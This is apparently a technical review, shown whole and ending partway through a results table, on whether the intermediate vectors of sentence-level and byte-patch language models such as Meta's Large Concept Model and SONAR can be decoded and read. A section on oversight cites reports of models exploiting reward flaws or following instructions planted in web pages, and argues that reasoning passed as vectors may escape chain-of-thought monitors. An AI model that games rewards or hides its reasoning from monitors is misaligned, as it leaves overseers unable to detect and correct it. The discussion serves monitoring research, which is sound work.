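# Reading the intermediate states of concept-level and byte-patch language models

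## Concept vectors, byte patches and what it means to read them

Concept-level and byte-patch language models are neural networks that process text in units other than tokens, the words or word fragments that most language models use. A concept-level model takes in and puts out one vector (a list of numbers) for each sentence. A byte-patch model starts from raw bytes and assigns one vector to each short run of them. Both have a decoder, a network that turns such vectors back into text, so their intermediate states seem readable in a way that those of ordinary models are not. The decoded text may not show what the model is computing, but researchers can test whether it does.

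### From tokens to larger units

An ordinary language model cuts its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of hidden layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The model uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In autoregressive generation, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

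To work with whole sentences, a system needs two more networks. An encoder E maps a sentence s to a vector x = E(s) of fixed size, and a decoder D maps the vector back to a sentence. When engineers train the pair so that D(E(s)) reproduces s, they have built an autoencoder. The decoder is usually an autoregressive language model in its own right. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, train theirs by minimising

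L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the sentence. Two things stand behind the bar: the vector x, and the tokens that the decoder has already written. Much of the difficulty of reading vectors comes from the second.

A concept-level model predicts the vector of the next sentence from the vectors of the sentences before it, relying on an encoder and a decoder to convert between sentences and vectors. Meta's Large Concept Model, described in *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024), uses SONAR, an existing multilingual sentence encoder and decoder whose weights stay frozen. At 10 to 20 tokens per sentence, the main network handles a sequence at least ten times shorter than a token model would. To continue generating, the system can either feed the predicted vector straight back in or decode it to a sentence, encode that sentence again and feed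 in the result. Re-encoding loses anything the sentence leaves out, while feeding the vector straight back means the model never receives the decoded sentence.

Byte patches are much smaller. A computer stores text as bytes, and a plain English letter takes up one. Running a large network at every byte would be wasteful, so the Byte Latent Transformer, also from Meta, runs its main network once per patch of several bytes and uses a smaller decoder to produce the individual bytes. A decoded patch is a short piece of text and seldom a full statement, so reading one is more like reading an ordinary model's next token than a step of reasoning.

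### Passed vectors and internal activations

A sentence-level model contains two kinds of vectors. The passed vector is the one the model feeds from one generation step to the next, which in this case is the predicted vector of a sentence. Internal activations are the vectors in the hidden layers between the model's input and output. The model's decoder applies only to the passed vector.

In the simplest version of the Large Concept Model, the hidden states and the SONAR vectors differ in size. A SONAR vector has 1,024 numbers. A linear layer maps it to 2,048, a stack of 32 layers transforms it, and another linear layer maps the result back to 1,024. The output of layer 16 therefore can't be fed to SONAR's decoder without a further mapping. In models where the two widths match, the problem is easier to overlook but remains, because the decoder wasn't trained on mid-layer vectors and nothing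 in the training required the middle layers to use the decoder's coordinates.

Evidence from ordinary token models suggests that such a mapping can be hard to learn. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied "verbalizers", language models that receive another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B named a country's currency correctly 79% of the time when reading its own activations. Ministral 8B, after training on Llama's activations, got almost none right.

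*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that later computation explicitly reuses from hidden vectors used within a single pass through the network. This distinction also matters for errors, because losing one of the problem's conditions from a reused state can affect every later step.

### Why readable states matter

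Many current models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. A monitor, usually another program, can read this text and flag signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a statement by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies. It reports that when models exploit flaws in their reward function or follow instructions planted in a web page, they often write this in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

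Korbak and colleagues argue for relying on the text partly because of the model's architecture. In a standard model, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but information can return from a late layer to an early one only through a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. They do not claim that the text is complete. Relevant reasoning may stay in the activations, and further training may move the wording away from ordinary language.

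A model that passes vectors instead of tokens doesn't have this constraint, which is the main reason to expect it to be harder to oversee. Korbak and colleagues warn that models reasoning in a continuous space might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues point out that a reader can see when written reasoning drops a condition of the problem, but can't see this by looking at a vector. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that safety cases based on such monitoring need advanced systems either to keep monitorable written reasoning or to have another model translate their reasoning into monitorable text.

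An attached decoder looks like such a translator, which raises hopes that the intermediate states can be read. People already read in sentences, a line of reasoning contains far fewer sentences than tokens, and the decoder is already part of the system. Hwang and colleagues say their tool for decoding intermediate states gives "intuitive transparency into the model's internal reasoning trajectories". Barrault and colleagues list better readability and easier local editing among the advantages of their design, though they mean the readability of long outputs, not of hidden reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also allow for hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible.

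The most direct comparison so far does not clearly support either expectation. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) put the correct answer into a prompt as a user's opinion and tested which monitors could detect that this hint had changed the model's answer. In arithmetic, written reasoning helped because it contradicted the answer in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on the hint, against 4% of the others. For models that reason in vectors, a crude projection of those vectors onto the vocabulary was enough for a fine-tuned monitor to close the gap with written reasoning. A decoder trained to put the vectors into words brought no improvement, and on commonsense questions its output was just a repeated, uninformative phrase beginning with "People". Classifiers that read the activations directly did best in most settings.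 All of these results come from one base model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned to rely on hints, so it seems unwise to generalise far from them.

Ferreira and colleagues also distinguish monitorability from faithfulness. A monitor succeeds if it can predict the behaviour from the text, whether or not the text reflects what caused the behaviour.

### Four questions to put to a readout

"The decoder can read the vector" may mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another. Each of the following questions has its own test.

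- **Does the decoder produce fluent text?** Reconstruction answers this: encode a known sentence, decode the vector and look at the result.
- **Is the text accurate?** For a known sentence, compare the output with the original. A vector that the model generated itself has no original, so the usual substitute is a round trip: decode it, encode the text again and measure how far the vector has moved, ‖E(D(x)) − x‖.
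- **How much of the text does the decoder supply from its own knowledge of language?** Run it on a random vector, or with no vector or other context from the model, and see how much of the text appears anyway.
- **Does later computation depend on what the text says?** Edit the vector, or swap it for the vector of a different sentence, and check whether the result changes to match.

In a hypothetical example, an encoder turns "The train leaves at 9:40" into a vector, and the decoder returns "The train leaves at 9:14". The model must work out when the train arrives, given a 50-minute journey.

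The reconstructed sentence is fluent but has a wrong detail. Four of its five words match the original, so it scores fairly well on word overlap, even though the error would make a passenger miss the train or wait for it. Its exact-match score is zero. This kind of error is plausible because Barrault and colleagues found numerical entries among the 5% of SONAR vectors whose decoded text suffers most from added noise.

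The round trip helps to locate the error. If encoding the 9:14 sentence gives a clearly different vector, the encoder does distinguish the two times, and the decoder has probably lost a detail that the original vector contained. If the two vectors are nearly the same, the encoder barely distinguishes the times, and the original vector contained little information about the exact time. Judging how close the vectors are requires a reference, such as the distances between vectors for the same sentence with other times in it. Even a short distance doesn't prove that two sentences mean the same thing, because distance in such a space only roughly follows differences in meaning.

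Vectors that a model generates pose a further problem, because a decoder tends to turn an almost valid vector into a well-formed sentence. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) report a related result in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*. They compress a chain of arithmetic steps into eight vectors and train a model to generate such vectors from the question alone. The text decoded from the generated vectors contained the right answer for 53.2% of test questions, while the model itself, answering from the same vectors, was right for 47.1%. They attribute the gap to defects in the generated vectors that the decoder smooths over. Good reconstruction of known text also does not predict good behaviour on generated vectors. Going from eight vectors to 32 raised exact reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4% but cut the accuracy of the decoded answers to 32.3%, and across 66 autoencoders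 the correlation between the two measures was −0.12.

The baseline measures how much each decoded word depends on the vector. After "The train leaves at", a time of day is likely whatever the vector contains. For each token, one can compare log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) with the same quantity when the decoder has no vector. If the two are about equal, the vector contributed little to that token. In the example, "train" would probably show a large difference, since nothing but the vector makes that word likely. If "14" shows almost no difference, the decoder produced a plausible number without relying on the vector.

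Published readouts have failed tests of this kind. Li and colleagues had verbalizers answer questions about six kinds of fact, such as which company makes a product. With Llama, the better of two methods averaged 64%, and so did the same model when given the original input text and no activations. In controlled experiments where the verbalizer had learned facts that the model under study had not, it often made up answers from what it had learned. A sentence decoder trained only to repeat its input has less room to do this than a general language model answering questions, but it also generates each token partly from the previous ones.

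None of these tests shows how the model uses the vector; testing that requires an intervention. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states the criterion that when the intermediate state of a faithful process is changed, its final prediction changes accordingly. If the model gives 10:30 as the arrival time, that fits the original 9:40, so the decoded 9:14 does not match what the model used. If it gives 10:04, which fits 9:14, the decoded text is wrong about the original sentence but may well be right about what the model is working with. A readout can therefore be faithful even when the reconstruction is inaccurate.

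One answer could be a coincidence, so the experimenter swaps in the vector for "The train leaves at 8:05" and checks whether the answer becomes 8:55. A change to any other time is not enough, because a random disturbance of the same size might also cause one. If the answer stays at 10:30, that suggests the model took the time from somewhere else, perhaps the question. Yuan and colleagues point out that a model that still has the original question can produce a plausible answer even when its intermediate state is damaged.

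Some papers claim faithfulness without testing it by intervention. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) concludes that latent reasoning vectors are "faithful, compressed encodings". It bases this on their geometric similarity to the states of a model that reasons in words, and on how well a linear map recovers the written steps. Those measurements show that the information is present in the vectors. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) is sympathetic to studying hidden states but treats such readouts as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

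The caution has some empirical support. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined two models that reason in vectors and found that on logic problems both could almost always reach the same answer without the latent steps. A decoder might render those steps perfectly and still describe something that was not needed to reach the answer. On tasks where the steps were necessary, the expected reasoning could be decoded for up to 65–93% of the correctly answered questions.

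## The SONAR encoder and decoder: what a sentence vector keeps and loses

Every sentence a user reads from Meta's Large Concept Model comes from SONAR's decoder, so the readout lacks whatever SONAR loses. The fairest way to measure those losses is to use vectors that SONAR's encoder produced from known sentences. SONAR dates from 2023 and was designed to translate between 200 languages and find matching sentences across them, not to read a model's reasoning.

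### One vector and three training signals

In an ordinary translation model, the decoder attends to a separate vector for each token of the source sentence. *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) starts from NLLB 1B, a translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, and averages the encoder's outputs into one vector. The decoder receives only this vector from the source, so it can't reliably recover any detail that the average lacks.

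Training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_MT + 0.1 · L_MSE + 0.01 · L_DAE

L_MT, the translation loss, is low when the decoder, given a sentence's vector, assigns a high probability to the sentence's translation. L_MSE is the mean squared error between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, so minimising it pulls the two together. L_DAE, the denoising autoencoding loss, trains the decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector of a corrupted copy. Minimising L_MSE alone could give every sentence the same vector. The other two losses prevent this because the decoder can't write different sentences from identical vectors.

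This mixture explains why the decoder tends to paraphrase. Suppose a French sentence is translated into English with "cautioned", but "warned" would fit the French equally well. Since L_MSE pulls the English vector towards the French one, training tends to erase the choice of word from the English vector, and the decoder then writes whichever word it assigns the higher probability. Duquenne and colleagues show this with a 36-word sentence about a diabetes researcher. The decoder replaced "chair" with "chairman", "cautioned" with "warned" and "early days" with "early stages", but kept the researcher's name, his university, its city and province, and the association he worked for.

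To choose the weights, Duquenne and colleagues compared several mixtures on Flores, a set of sentences with translations in 200 languages. One test, xsim++, uses only the encoder. It takes the vector of a non-English sentence and finds the nearest English vector among many candidates, which include the correct translation and copies of it with a changed name, number or causal relation. The score is the percentage of sentences for which the nearest candidate is wrong.

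| Training signals | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Translation into English (BLEU) | xsim++ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain autoencoding | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and squared error (weight 0.1) | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3% |
| SONAR (all three) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2% |
| SONAR with a retrained decoder | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2% |

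Plain autoencoding, in which the decoder copies the sentence, brought reconstruction to 94.6 on average over the 200 languages. A single vector can therefore hold nearly all of a sentence's wording. But the encoder then gave the same meaning quite different vectors in different languages, and translation into English lost almost half its score. SONAR's developers wanted vectors that don't depend on the language, so they chose a training mixture that reconstructs far less exactly. Most of the loss of wording in SONAR comes from this choice, not from the limit of 1,024 numbers per vector.

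### What the reconstruction scores measure

BLEU, the measure in the table, comes from machine translation and runs from 0 to 100. It compares the decoded text with the original by counting short runs of words. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the output that also occur in the original, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the corresponding shares for runs of two, three and four words. Then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

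where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the original, in which case it is lower. For "The train leaves at 9:14", decoded from the vector of "The train leaves at 9:40", the four shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.2, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of about 67. (Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before computing the score, and Duquenne and colleagues count word fragments instead of words.)

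BLEU doesn't weight words by their importance. The three harmless synonyms in the sentence about the diabetes researcher lower its score to about 82. If the decoder had instead changed only the university's city from Halifax to another, the score would have been about 93. Readers therefore can't tell from BLEU whether the facts survived, and a moderate score may reflect only a change of vocabulary.

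Scores for English are much higher than the average over 200 languages. When Barrault and colleagues tested the original SONAR decoder on English text in 2024, it scored 79.5 on Flores, 75.9 on news articles, 75.7 on C4 web text and 70.5 on Project Gutenberg books. They may have calculated the scores differently from the 2023 paper, but probably not differently enough to explain the gap.

They also measured how length affects reconstruction, to decide how to split documents into sentences. They took about 500,000 sentences from 10,000 documents, encoded and decoded each one, and grouped the BLEU scores by character count. With standard sentence splitters, reconstruction was worst for sentences longer than about 250 characters, so they set a maximum length and split anything longer. Elsewhere, the paper reports a drop of only 1–2% for long sentences, presumably for text below such a limit.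 A break in the wrong place can also leave a fragment that is harder to decode reliably than the full sentence, even though it is shorter.

### The same vector under another decoder

The last two rows of the table report results for the same sentence vectors, because Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder further. For each sentence, they picked a random point on the line between its vector and its translation's vector, and trained the decoder to write the translation from that point. This raised the reconstruction score from 32.4 to 41.7.

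Barrault and colleagues obtained a larger gain in English. They fine-tuned a decoder on a sample of the Large Concept Model's training text, adding random noise to the vectors so that the decoder would learn to handle imperfect ones. Its score rose from 79.5 to 88.0 on Flores, from 75.7 to 87.5 on C4, and from 70.5 to 85.6 on the Gutenberg books, where the gain was largest. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the noise, because the new decoder also specialised in English, while the old one had to serve 200 languages, and it was trained on the kind of text the team cared about.

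A readout therefore depends on both the vector and the decoder. If the old decoder writes "warned" and the new one writes "cautioned", the new wording may have been in the vector all along, in a form the old decoder didn't use, so a poor reconstruction is weak evidence that the encoder dropped something. A good reconstruction may come partly from guessing, as Duquenne and colleagues warn, and a decoder trained on English web text can better guess how an English web sentence continues. Comparing the decoders doesn't show whether the new one recovers more from the vector or just guesses better.

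A decoder trained on noisy vectors learns to write the original, clean sentence from a damaged vector. This is useful for running the Large Concept Model, but it makes damage harder to detect from the decoded text. Decoding the same vector with this decoder and the one trained without noise, then comparing the outputs, would be a simple check, although both decoders can get the same detail wrong.

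### Fragility: how much noise a sentence survives

Barrault and colleagues call a vector fragile if a small disturbance makes the decoded text lose its meaning. They measure this for a piece of text w in four steps.

1. Encode the text to get x = encode(w), and rescale each of the 1,024 numbers by subtracting a typical value μ (the median over many texts) and dividing by a typical spread σ (the interquartile range). This puts all of the numbers on a similar scale.
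2. Mix the result with a vector ε of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution: √(1−α) · (x − μ)/σ + √α · ε. The noise level α lies between 0, which leaves the sentence untouched, and 1, which leaves only noise. Because the squares of the two weights add up to 1, the mixture stays about as large as a normal vector.
3. Undo the rescaling and decode the mixture, which gives a new text w′.
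4. Score how similar w′ is to w, average over noise levels and random draws, and put a minus sign in front: fragility(w) = −E[score(w, w′)].

If the similarity score runs from 0 to 1, fragility is near −1 for a text that most noise barely changes and near 0 for one that even slight noise changes completely.

The team applied this to 50 million random text fragments, each at nine noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes 450 million disturbed vectors. Even the lowest level is a large disturbance, with a weight of 0.95 on the sentence and 0.32 on the noise. The averages are therefore more informative about how texts withstand heavy damage than about the effect of a slight displacement.

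They measured the similarity between the two texts with BLEU and with the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point in the same direction) of their vectors in mGTE, an encoder unrelated to SONAR. As the noise grew, BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity. This may mean that noise changes the wording before it changes the meaning, which would be consistent with a decoder that paraphrases. But cosine similarity is also insensitive to detail, since two sentences that differ only in a date may have almost the same vector in an encoder like mGTE. The curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

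On both measures, the noise-trained decoder's scores fell much more slowly than the original decoder's. Fragility therefore depends partly on the decoder, even though it is defined as a property of the text. Length mattered more here than for undisturbed vectors, and Barrault and colleagues conclude that sentences of more than 250 characters can be "extremely challenging" for SONAR and for models built on it. Short technical phrases were often more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

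The most fragile 5% was typically links, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that switches between languages. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR's training data contained little such material or that its tokenizer handles it badly. Yet they report that SONAR reconstructs links, references, numbers and code "surprisingly well" when the vector is left unperturbed. A number decoded from a vector that came straight from the encoder is therefore fairly likely to be right. If the vector is slightly off, as a model's predicted vector usually will be, the number is among the first things to doubt, even when the sentence around it reads well.

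Measuring fragility takes many decodings per text, so the team trained a small three-layer network to estimate it from the vector alone. They used the estimates to give fragile sentences less weight in training, but the network could in principle also flag, before decoding, vectors whose readouts deserve little trust. How well this would work on vectors that didn't come from the encoder is an open question.

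### How many bits reach the decoder

Barrault and colleagues compressed SONAR vectors to a fixed number of bits for a variant of the Large Concept Model that predicts discrete codes. Their experiment also roughly measures how much of a vector the decoder needs.

The method, residual vector quantisation, approximates a vector in stages. Each stage has a codebook of 8,192 standard vectors, which the team derived from 15 million English sentences. The software picks the entry in the first codebook closest to the sentence vector and subtracts it from that vector. It then does the same to the remainder with the second codebook, and so on through 64 codebooks. The sum of the 64 chosen entries approximates the original vector. Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, because 2¹³ = 8,192, so the whole description takes 64 × 13 = 832 bits.

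When given these approximations, the original SONAR decoder kept around 70% of the BLEU score it reached on the exact vectors. If each of the 1,024 numbers takes up 32 bits, an exact vector has 32,768 bits, about 40 times the 832 bits in an approximation. The decoder therefore received at most 832 bits of information about the sentence from an approximation, and had to supply the rest of its output itself.

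A sentence needs few bits if the decoder knows the language. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from the results that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who has seen the previous 100 characters. At that rate, a 120-character sentence carries 72 to 156 bits. An isolated sentence carries somewhat more because its opening words have no context, but 832 bits should still be several times what an ideal code would need to reproduce it exactly.

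The score dropped by 30% partly because the codebooks minimise the distance between vectors, not the number of wrong words. Many of the bits describe features of the vector that make no difference to the text, while a digit in a date may depend on a small displacement that the approximation rounds away. The decoder also contributed to the drop, since it scored higher with the same codes after the team fine-tuned it on 1.2 million English sentences with approximated vectors. BLEU also exaggerates small changes. In the diabetes sentence, three altered words out of 36 lowered the score by 18 points. The experiment suggests that the nominal size of the vector is a poor guide to how much text it carries, and that most of its precision is irrelevant to the decoder. It does not show that 30% of a sentence's content needs more than 832 bits.

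### Tests that leave the decoder out

Researchers can also test what a vector contains without decoding it. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the vector alone. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's 1,024 numbers for each possible answer. If it succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract.

In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of this kind on vectors from several encoders. The tasks included recognising the topic of a sentence, the intention behind a request, and whether a product review describes something that didn't happen. Average accuracy was 58.5% with SONAR vectors, 61.5% with LaBSE (an older encoder that has no decoder) and 63.7% with the general-purpose encoder mE5. So although SONAR vectors were the easiest to turn back into text, they weren't the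 easiest to classify. This can happen because a 24-layer decoder can extract information that a weighted sum can't. A property may therefore be plain in the decoded sentence but hard to find in the vector with a simple probe.

SONAR seems to encode at least the topic of a sentence in much the same way across languages. When Janeiro and colleagues applied a topic classifier trained only on French SONAR vectors to 199 other languages, it kept on average 92% of its French accuracy.

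xsim++ is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the vector keeps names and numbers, because its altered candidates differ from the correct translation in such details. SONAR's error rate was 4.8% for French sentences and 6.5% for Russian. Across the 98 languages it shares with two older encoders, its error rate was 9.3%, compared with 15.4% for LaBSE. So for languages with plenty of training data, the encoder usually places "12 ships" and "15 ships" far enough apart to tell which one matches a foreign sentence. If the decoder still writes the wrong number, the error is more likely to come from the decoder than from the vector.

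That inference has limits. An xsim++ score combines errors on changed names, numbers and causal relations into one rate, so encoders with equal scores may fail on different things. Some errors will come more from poor alignment between two languages than from missing detail. The test also covers only near neighbours. Barrault and colleagues point out that SONAR's training keeps sentences of very similar meaning close together but does not ensure any particular distance between loosely related ones, so a moderately large distance in a round trip is hard to interpret. All of these measurements come from teams at Meta that built SONAR, its successor or a model on top of it.

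### Omnilingual SONAR

The results so far describe an encoder from 2023 and the decoders that Meta's teams paired with it up to 2024. Results for names, numbers and negation have changed with the encoder's successor, which Janeiro and colleagues built from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model. They extended it in stages from 200 languages to more than 4,200 language varieties, as well as computer code and mathematical formulas. The vector still has 1,024 numbers and is still the decoder's only input.

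The main change is in the training signals. Instead of the squared error, which only pulls translations together, the team used a contrastive loss, which also pushes other sentences away. In a late stage they had a larger Llama model write altered versions of each sentence. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these included "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and a version with 12 units. With x as the vector of the source sentence, y that of its translation and h those of the altered versions, the corresponding part of the loss is

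−log [ e^s(x,y) / ( e^s(x,y) + Σₕ e^s(x,h) ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity multiplied by a constant. The loss is small only if the translation lies much closer to the source than every altered version does. An encoder that ignored "not" would do badly on it.

The xsim++ error rate over some 200 languages fell from SONAR's 15.3% to 6.1%. This gain should be discounted a little, because the team modelled its altered sentences on the idea behind xsim++. Ablation experiments, short training runs that add one ingredient at a time, suggest that the altered sentences account for the smaller part of the gain. The error rate was 16.2% with the contrastive loss alone, 8.95% after adding the decoder and its translation loss, and 7.06% after also adding the altered sentences. Having to produce the text from the vector evidently forces a good deal of detail into the vector. Linear classifiers also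 did better on the new vectors, with an average accuracy of 71.1%.

The decoded text also improved, but by less. In translation into English on Flores, chrF++, a score based mainly on matching runs of characters, rose from 52.9 to 55.4. The decoder's final training is again on translation, so there is little reason to expect it to reproduce a sentence word for word.

In one ablation, Janeiro and colleagues extended the encoder to new languages, left the decoder unchanged, and varied the loss for the original 200 languages. When the loss included the squared distance to the old vectors, the xsim++ error was 5.6% and the decoder scored 56.0 on chrF++. When they removed that term and kept only the contrastive ones, the xsim++ error was 5.5%, but the decoder's score fell to 31.0. The new vectors distinguished sentences as well as before, but they had moved away from the positions the decoder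 had learned to decode. Judging the vectors by their decoded text would therefore wrongly suggest that they had lost much of their content.

Janeiro and colleagues also trained a model with a stronger decoder, built around Llama 3.2 3B, to reproduce whole documents from the sequence of their sentence vectors. On 100 documents averaging 6,725 characters, it reached a BLEU score of 99.7, close to a perfect copy. However, the decoder has access to all of a document's sentence vectors at once, so it can use one sentence to resolve an uncertain name or number in another. The score therefore doesn't show how accurately a decoder can reconstruct a sentence from its vector alone.

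## Meta's Large Concept Model: decoding predicted sentences

The Large Concept Model predicts sentence vectors that SONAR's decoder turns into text, so there is no original sentence to compare the decoded text with. Barrault and colleagues built it as a proof of concept and tested it on continuing documents, writing stories, summarising articles and expanding summaries. None of these tasks has an answer that depends on intermediate steps, so the decoded sentences are the model's output, with no separate reasoning to read. But the model also uses the predicted vectors to generate later sentences, and those vectors may contain information that the decoded text leaves out.

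### One generation step

Suppose a user supplies the first three sentences of a story.

1. A program called Segment any Text splits the story into sentences and breaks up anything longer than 200 characters.
2. SONAR's frozen encoder turns the sentences into vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃.
3. The main network uses these to compute x̂₄, its prediction for the vector of the fourth sentence.
4. The system appends x̂₄ to the sequence, and the network predicts x̂₅ from x₁, x₂, x₃ and x̂₄.
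5. SONAR's decoder turns x̂₄, x̂₅ and any later predictions into text.

Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text." Generation stops when the cosine similarity between a predicted vector and that sentence's vector exceeds 0.9. It also stops when two successive predictions are that similar to each other, presumably because the model has begun to repeat itself.

Barrault and colleagues strongly imply, but don't state, that the system appends x̂₄ itself rather than an encoding of its decoded text. They contrast their model with SentenceVAE, an earlier sentence-level model with separate input and output spaces, which must decode each predicted sentence and encode it again before continuing. They also point out that a user can decode a finished sequence of vectors into another language without running the model again. Both stopping rules also compare vectors rather than text.

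The decoded sentence can therefore leave out something that the next step receives. Let ŝ = D(x̂) be the decoded sentence. If the system re-encoded its text, the next step would receive E(ŝ). It actually receives

x̂ = E(ŝ) + r

where r is the part of the vector that the sentence doesn't account for. A predicted vector might lie between those of "The train leaves at 9:40" and "The train leaves at 9:14". The decoder has to write one time, but the next prediction starts from the point in between. The remainder r could reflect a near tie between two continuations, a detail that the decoder missed, or plain prediction error.

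Pre-training gives some reason to doubt that the model puts useful information in r. The context always consists of vectors that the encoder made from real sentences, and the loss compares each prediction only with the true next sentence, so the network isn't rewarded for placing information in x̂₄ that would help it later. This could change if developers trained the model on the quality of whole generated texts, for example by reinforcement learning. Even without such training, r could affect later sentences by accident, because the network wasn't trained on context vectors that differ slightly from the encoder's.

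### Regression and the averaging problem

Barrault and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the next vector, using models with about 1.6 billion parameters each. The simplest, Base-LCM, outputs one vector, x̂. Training minimises the squared distance ‖x̂ − x‖² between x̂ and the vector x of the true next sentence.

The trouble is that a story can continue in many ways. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that two next sentences, with vectors (1,0) and (0,1), are equally likely. If the network predicts (a,b), its expected squared error is

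½[(a − 1)² + b²] + ½[a² + (b − 1)²] = (a − ½)² + (b − ½)² + ½

The average error is smallest at (0.5,0.5), where it equals 0.5. If the network predicted one of the two sentences instead, its error would be 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1. Training therefore favours the midpoint, even though neither sentence is there. The decoder may turn the midpoint into one of the two sentences, a mixture of them or something unrelated to both.

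In general, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the probability-weighted mean of the possible answers. If the first sentence had a probability of 90%, the best prediction would be (0.9, 0.1), which is close enough to that sentence that the decoder would probably write it. Averaging does the most harm when many different continuations are plausible. Readers can't see this in the output, because the decoder writes a definite sentence either way.

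### Diffusion and quantised versions

Diffusion models, which developers first used to generate images, avoid the problem by sampling one of the possible answers. In training, the software mixes the vector x of the true next sentence with random noise ε,

z = αx + σε, with α² + σ² = 1

and the network learns to recover x from z and the preceding sentences. To generate a sentence, the system starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Barrault and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels and usually generated in 40 steps.

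The diffusion versions also minimise squared error, so it may seem odd that they escape averaging. The difference is that the noisy vector is part of the input. With the same two sentences, the best estimate of x is p·(1,0) + (1 − p)·(0,1), where

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(z₁ − z₂)/σ²))

For z = (0.9, 0.1), when the vector is almost all noise (α² = 0.01), p is 0.52 and the estimate is still close to the midpoint. At α² = 0.5, p is 0.76. At α² = 0.9, p is above 0.999 and the model has in effect chosen the first sentence, though different starting noise could have led it to the second.

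In the one-tower version, a single 32-layer network processes both the clean vectors of the earlier sentences and the noisy vector of the next one. The two-tower version has a five-layer contextualiser that processes the earlier sentences and a 13-layer denoiser that repeatedly removes noise from the next sentence's vector while attending to the contextualiser's outputs.

Both versions use guidance, which strengthens the influence of the context. At each step, the two-tower model makes one estimate with the earlier sentences and one without them. At the usual setting, the system takes three times the first estimate minus twice the second, then partly rescales the result. The final vector therefore deliberately exaggerates what the context suggests, so it is not a fair sample of likely next sentences.

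The amount of computation between readable vectors matters for oversight. Korbak and colleagues argued that written reasoning is worth monitoring because a long chain of dependent steps in an ordinary model must pass through written tokens. In the two-tower model, a signal can pass through 5 + 40 × 13 = 525 layers before the model finishes a sentence vector. In the one-tower model, it can pass through 40 × 32 = 1,280. A 32-layer token model would also pass a signal through 480 layers while writing a 15-token sentence, but it would write a token after every 32 layers.

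The quantised versions build the vector from the 64 codebooks used to compress SONAR vectors, starting from zeros and adding one entry from each codebook in turn. One variant assigns a probability to each of the 8,192 entries in the next codebook, much as a token model does with its vocabulary. The other predicts the difference between the sum so far and the target vector, and the system then picks a codebook entry close to that difference. In both variants, the final sum may not correspond to a sensible sentence.

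Later projects have also looked for alternatives to plain regression. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) compute the training loss from the frozen decoder's token predictions and need no diffusion sampler. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose concepts are groups of tokens and warns that direct regression can produce arbitrary vectors. The model instead predicts probabilities for codebook entries and uses them as weights to average the entries. This keeps predictions within the range that the codebooks span, but the model still trains on squared error, so it can still predict a blend of two likely answers.

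### Distances before and after decoding

Barrault and colleagues tested the five versions on ROC-stories, a set of mostly five-sentence stories, and on three other collections of text. At each position, the model received the true preceding sentences and predicted the next vector. They measured how far this prediction was from the vector of the true next sentence. They then decoded the prediction into text, encoded that text, and measured how far the new vector was from the true one.

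Mutual information, their measure of how well the decoded sentence fits the context, uses a separate small language model, GPT-2:

MI = [log p(ŝ | context) − log p(ŝ)] / (number of tokens in ŝ)

It is high when the preceding sentences make the decoded sentence much easier to predict. The last column of the table comes from a different test. The researchers fine-tuned the models to write whole stories, and another network scored the stories' coherence from 0 to 1.

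| Version | Distance to true vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Mutual information | Coherence of whole stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.062 | 0.482 |
| One-tower diffusion | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
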